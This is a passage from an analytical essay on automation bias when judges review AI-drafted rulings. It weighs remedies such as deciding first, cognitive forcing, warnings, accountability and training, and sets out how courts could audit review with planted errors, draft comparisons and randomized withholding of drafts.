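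The design also made the AI's assessment the default, so even people who had decided first ended by confirming or changing the AI's answer rather than their own. A court could reverse this by treating the judge's note as the decision and requiring a written reason for any departure from it. Dezem's routine in São Paulo goes further, because he tells the model what he has decided and asks it only to write the text. These experiments do not test his way of working, since the AI gives no independent view of the outcome that could influence him.

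Other research is more favorable to deciding first. Agudo and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people estimated whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. Those who made their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's, then revised it, were the most accurate, ahead of people who saw the algorithm's estimate first and people who never saw it. Agudo and colleagues also suspect that deciding first helps explain the small effect of machine advice in Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi's *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*.

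### Making people stop and think

Deciding first is one of several cognitive forcing techniques, which interrupt quick, intuitive decisions and make people think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared three of them. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons, but it overlooked the right ingredient in a quarter of the pictures.

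Some participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately, and others worked without AI. With the forcing techniques, participants had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see the suggestion. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Pictures where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

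The forcing techniques recovered 19 of the 41 percentage points that people lost when the AI misled them, without reducing overall accuracy. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three techniques, so their experiment provides no evidence that deciding first works better than a short wait.

People tended to catch fewer of the AI's errors with the designs they liked and trusted more. A court that chose its drafting tool by asking judges which they preferred could therefore end up with the one that did least to help them catch errors. The techniques also worked better for people who enjoy demanding mental work, at least when they had to choose both the ingredient to remove and its best replacement.

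*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that too much interruption can overload people and make them perform worse. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research suggesting that forcing techniques can worsen automation bias, and mentions doctors who tire of constant alerts. A judge who has to tick "I have formed my own view" before opening each of two hundred drafts will probably soon tick it without thinking. Writing down an outcome, an amount and the main reasons takes longer, but is harder to do without having looked at the case.

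### What deciding first costs

If the judge in the contract dispute already spends two hours reading the file and weighing the evidence, deciding first adds little time. Reviewing a draft instead of writing the ruling saves 80 minutes, and a 15-minute note of the decision would reduce that saving to 65 minutes.

Thumma's sequence takes much more of the judge's time. Suppose that findings of fact and legal conclusions take up 90 of the 120 minutes the judge used to spend writing. AI could then save at most 30 minutes, minus the time needed to check its work. Deciding first also undercuts a court's hope of saving time on reading, because in a repetitive case, a judge who would otherwise open the draft first would have to read the file before it.

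Deciding first also does nothing about the danger Liu and Li describe, that AI will strengthen whatever the judge already thinks. It protects the judge from being swayed by the AI's draft, but the AI can still supply arguments for the judge's own mistakes.

Agudo and colleagues suggest that people should decide first and AI should then give a second opinion, with another person or a committee examining any disagreement. Few trial courts could afford a committee for ordinary cases. Without one, a wrong second opinion could still mislead the judge, as wrong assessments in their study misled many people who had already judged the case correctly.

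The judge could reduce that danger by asking the AI what evidence or arguments the decision has overlooked, but not who should win or how much to award. The reply might point to a clause that caps the damages, which the judge can look up in the contract. If the AI simply replied "€40,000", it would give the judge a new anchor with nothing to look up.

The judge's own note can also become an anchor. After writing down €70,000, a judge may be slow to accept a good reason for €50,000. The finding that German students' sentences did not depend on which side spoke first is little evidence about this risk, because the students had heard both demands before committing to a figure.

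### Warnings beside the machine's advice

A warning takes almost no time, less than any other remedy. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores but required written cautions to accompany them. One caution is that studies have raised questions about whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.

In *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the cautions on 878 Americans with jury experience, using 50 past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. The cautions changed people's estimates of the risk and their confidence, but did not change their bail decisions or make them better at identifying the defendants who went on to reoffend. Putting the cautions into plain language and adding that the predictions were not very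 accurate made essentially no difference.

A bail decision has only two outcomes, so a small change in the estimated risk will alter it only in borderline cases. A warning might have more effect on an award of damages, which the judge can adjust by any amount. But it would improve the award only if it helped the judge see when the draft's figure was wrong, and these warnings did not help people tell good advice from bad.

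Stronger measures changed decisions for the worse. When Engel and Grgić-Hlača combined striking graphical warnings with feedback and payment for correct answers, people followed the machine's advice less, but they mainly rejected advice that was closer to the truth. A court that put a red warning banner above every draft could likewise lead its judges to discard sound drafts.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists helping people form accurate expectations of a system as a possible remedy for automation bias. The Wisconsin experiment suggests that a general statement about accuracy is not enough. The students in the early flight simulator also knew that their aid could fail, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions. A specific warning might work better, such as a notice from the drafting tool that it found no page on which the defendant answered the damages claim. The judge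 would then know what to look for, but these experiments did not test such warnings.

### Accountability and training

The main evidence that accountability reduces automation bias is the flight simulation that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000, in which people showed less of it when they had to answer for their performance or accuracy. The effect may depend on what people are accountable for, since a judge whose court counts only the number of rulings is accountable mainly for speed.

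In a similar experiment with professional pilots, however, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation bias* that making pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automated systems more, but that may be because careful people are more likely to feel accountable.

Judges are more like the pilots than the students because they already sign their rulings and risk reversal. Another rule to remind them that they are responsible may therefore add little.

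Training has a mixed record too. In another flight simulation by Skitka and her co-authors, lessons on automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Judges given similar lessons might look up more of the cases in a draft but still miss an argument it leaves out. In Pakistan, training changed what judges asked JudgeGPT to do, but nobody measured whether they caught more of its mistakes. Doctors with 20 hours of training still did much worse when ChatGPT's advice contained errors.

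If judges start with familiar issues, as Schlegel advises, they can see at once when the tool is wrong. Such feedback helped students stop trusting a bad chatbot. But judges who see the tool do well on simple motions may trust it too much on harder ones. They could also practise on difficult closed cases in which a colleague has already identified the faults in the draft.

### Reasons that persuade and citations that can be checked

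AI drafts contain both reasons and citations, and the two may affect reviewers differently. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which 308 Americans answered eight questions on little-known facts, each with two possible answers, with help from a language model. The model's answers were right half the time and came alone, with an explanation, with links to three sources, or with both. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the model.

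| | Answer alone | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Model wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree with the model more, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them agree more when it was right and less when it was wrong, which is what a court would want. But an AI draft contains both an explanation and sources, and when people saw both, they followed wrong answers almost as often as when they saw the answer alone.

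As in Shaw and Nave's experiments, many people would have got the questions wrong without help, so the percentages overstate over-reliance. The comparison between formats is still fair.

Sources help only if people open them, and 189 of the 308 participants never did. When the model was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but did not open them. The people who opened sources may have been more careful to begin with, and most of their answers in these cases were still wrong, although the sources were generally accurate.

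Explanations sometimes revealed the model's mistakes by contradicting themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, alongside population figures that put the share at about half. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. Judges can also look for contradictions, though better models will produce fewer of them.

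These results support giving a drafting tool links straight to the relevant page of the file, like the highlighted passages that Worledge and colleagues used in Los Angeles. A court could also show the judge the passages first, so that the judge reads the evidence before seeing the draft's conclusion.

### How a court could check whether its review is real

Since none of these remedies is certain to work, a court that uses AI drafts needs to find out how its own judges review them. The most direct way is to insert known mistakes into drafts from closed cases, where no party could be harmed, and have judges review them. Some mistakes would be errors in the text, such as a wrong filing date or a precedent that held the opposite of what the draft claims. Others would be omissions, such as a missing defence. The court would also include unaltered drafts, to count how often judges changed good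 text for the worse.

Some judges would have to decide the same cases without drafts to provide a baseline. The court could also check for anchoring by giving half of the remaining judges a draft that awards €40,000 and the other half an otherwise identical draft that awards €70,000.

Judges who know they are taking a test will probably read more carefully than usual, so the test is likely to overstate how well they review drafts. They may also become more suspicious than they ever would in ordinary work if half the drafts contain errors. In Raji and Liu's model of judges' behaviour, each mistake a judge notices makes them less likely to follow the machine afterwards. Scattering a few errors over several months would give a more realistic result but take longer.

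A court can also save every draft and compare it with the signed ruling. It should separate substantive changes from changes of wording, since the judges in Harris County sometimes altered only a title. A low rate of change is worrying mainly when the drafts are often wrong. In Catalonia, a tool called RisCanvi rates prisoners' risk of reoffending. Officials depart from its ratings only 3.2% of the time, according to figures cited by Agudo and colleagues, yet only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend.

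The comparison becomes much more useful if judges record a decision first. Suppose a judge writes down €70,000, then reads a draft that proposes €40,000 and signs a ruling for €45,000. The judge has moved €25,000 of the €30,000 difference towards the draft. In a single case, a good argument in the draft might explain the change. If the same judge moved most of the way in nearly every case, whether the draft's figure was higher or lower, the court would have reason to think that the drafts were determining the amounts. These records would reveal a judge's private deliberations, so the judiciary would have to control access to them.

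Time records can show whether a judge opened the file before the draft and looked at the pages the draft cites. They are easy to misread, because a judge may work on paper or leave a document open while doing something else. They are most informative when a judge's habits change. If the time spent on each draft falls by half over a year while the cases and the tool stay the same, the judge may have become complacent, or may have become quicker at checking.

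Finally, the court could withhold AI drafts from a random sample of cases, as Dane County did with its risk score. If claimants won more often or received larger awards in cases with drafts, the drafts would be the likely cause. If claimants normally win 60% of the time, the court would need about 1,500 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 65%.

A judge's habits can also carry over between cases with and without AI drafts. A judge who has read hundreds of drafts may start to reason like them even when working alone, which would make the two groups of cases look more alike than they should. Raji and Liu point to a design in which researchers vary the share of cases with the intervention from one group to another. In courts, some judges could receive drafts in every case, some in half and some in none.

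### A test with 20 planted errors

If a judge reviews drafts containing 20 planted errors and catches 12, the observed catch rate is 60%, but the judge might have been lucky or unlucky with these drafts. A standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval for the judge's true rate of about 36% to 81%. If the true rate were 36%, the judge would catch 12 or more errors in only about one in 40 such tests. If it were 81%, catching 12 or fewer would be just as rare.

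The court may conclude that this judge's review has some value but is not close to perfect. It cannot tell whether the judge catches more than half of the errors. It also cannot rank this judge below a colleague who caught 15, because the colleague's interval, about 51% to 91%, overlaps widely with this judge's.

In the invented set of 1,000 cases, where 50 drafts were wrong, a judge with a catch rate between 36% and 81% would sign between about 10 and 32 bad drafts. With 200 planted errors and 120 caught, the interval would narrow to between about 53% and 67%. A court could reach 200 by testing ten judges, but the result would describe the group and could hide one judge who caught almost nothing.

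The kinds of error a judge misses can matter more than the total. If ten of the 20 errors were visible and ten were omissions, the judge might have caught nine of the visible ones but only three omissions. If both kinds were equally easy to catch, a gap that large would arise by chance in only about one in 50 tests. The court could then conclude that this judge needs help noticing what drafts leave out, such as a checklist of the parties' arguments, more than another reminder to verify citations.

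### Why appeals are a weak test

Courts already count appeals, but these counts are an incomplete measure of quality because they miss mistakes that the losing party doesn't notice, doesn't think worth challenging or can't afford to challenge.

In the Los Angeles debt cases, only 6% of defendants responded. If a court with the same response rate issued 1,000 rulings and 30 wrongly favoured the claimant, only about two of those 30 would affect a defendant who took part, assuming the errors were spread evenly across cases. If review deteriorated and the number of wrong rulings doubled to 60, about four would. Even if all of these defendants appealed, the court would see about two extra appeals, which it could easily attribute to chance.

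Appeals are more informative in large commercial cases, where both sides have lawyers who read the ruling closely. Even there, a well-written AI draft might persuade the losing side not to appeal, so the appeal rate could fall even if the decisions were no better. Appeals also reveal little about anchoring, because a draft can anchor a judge without causing an error that a party could appeal.
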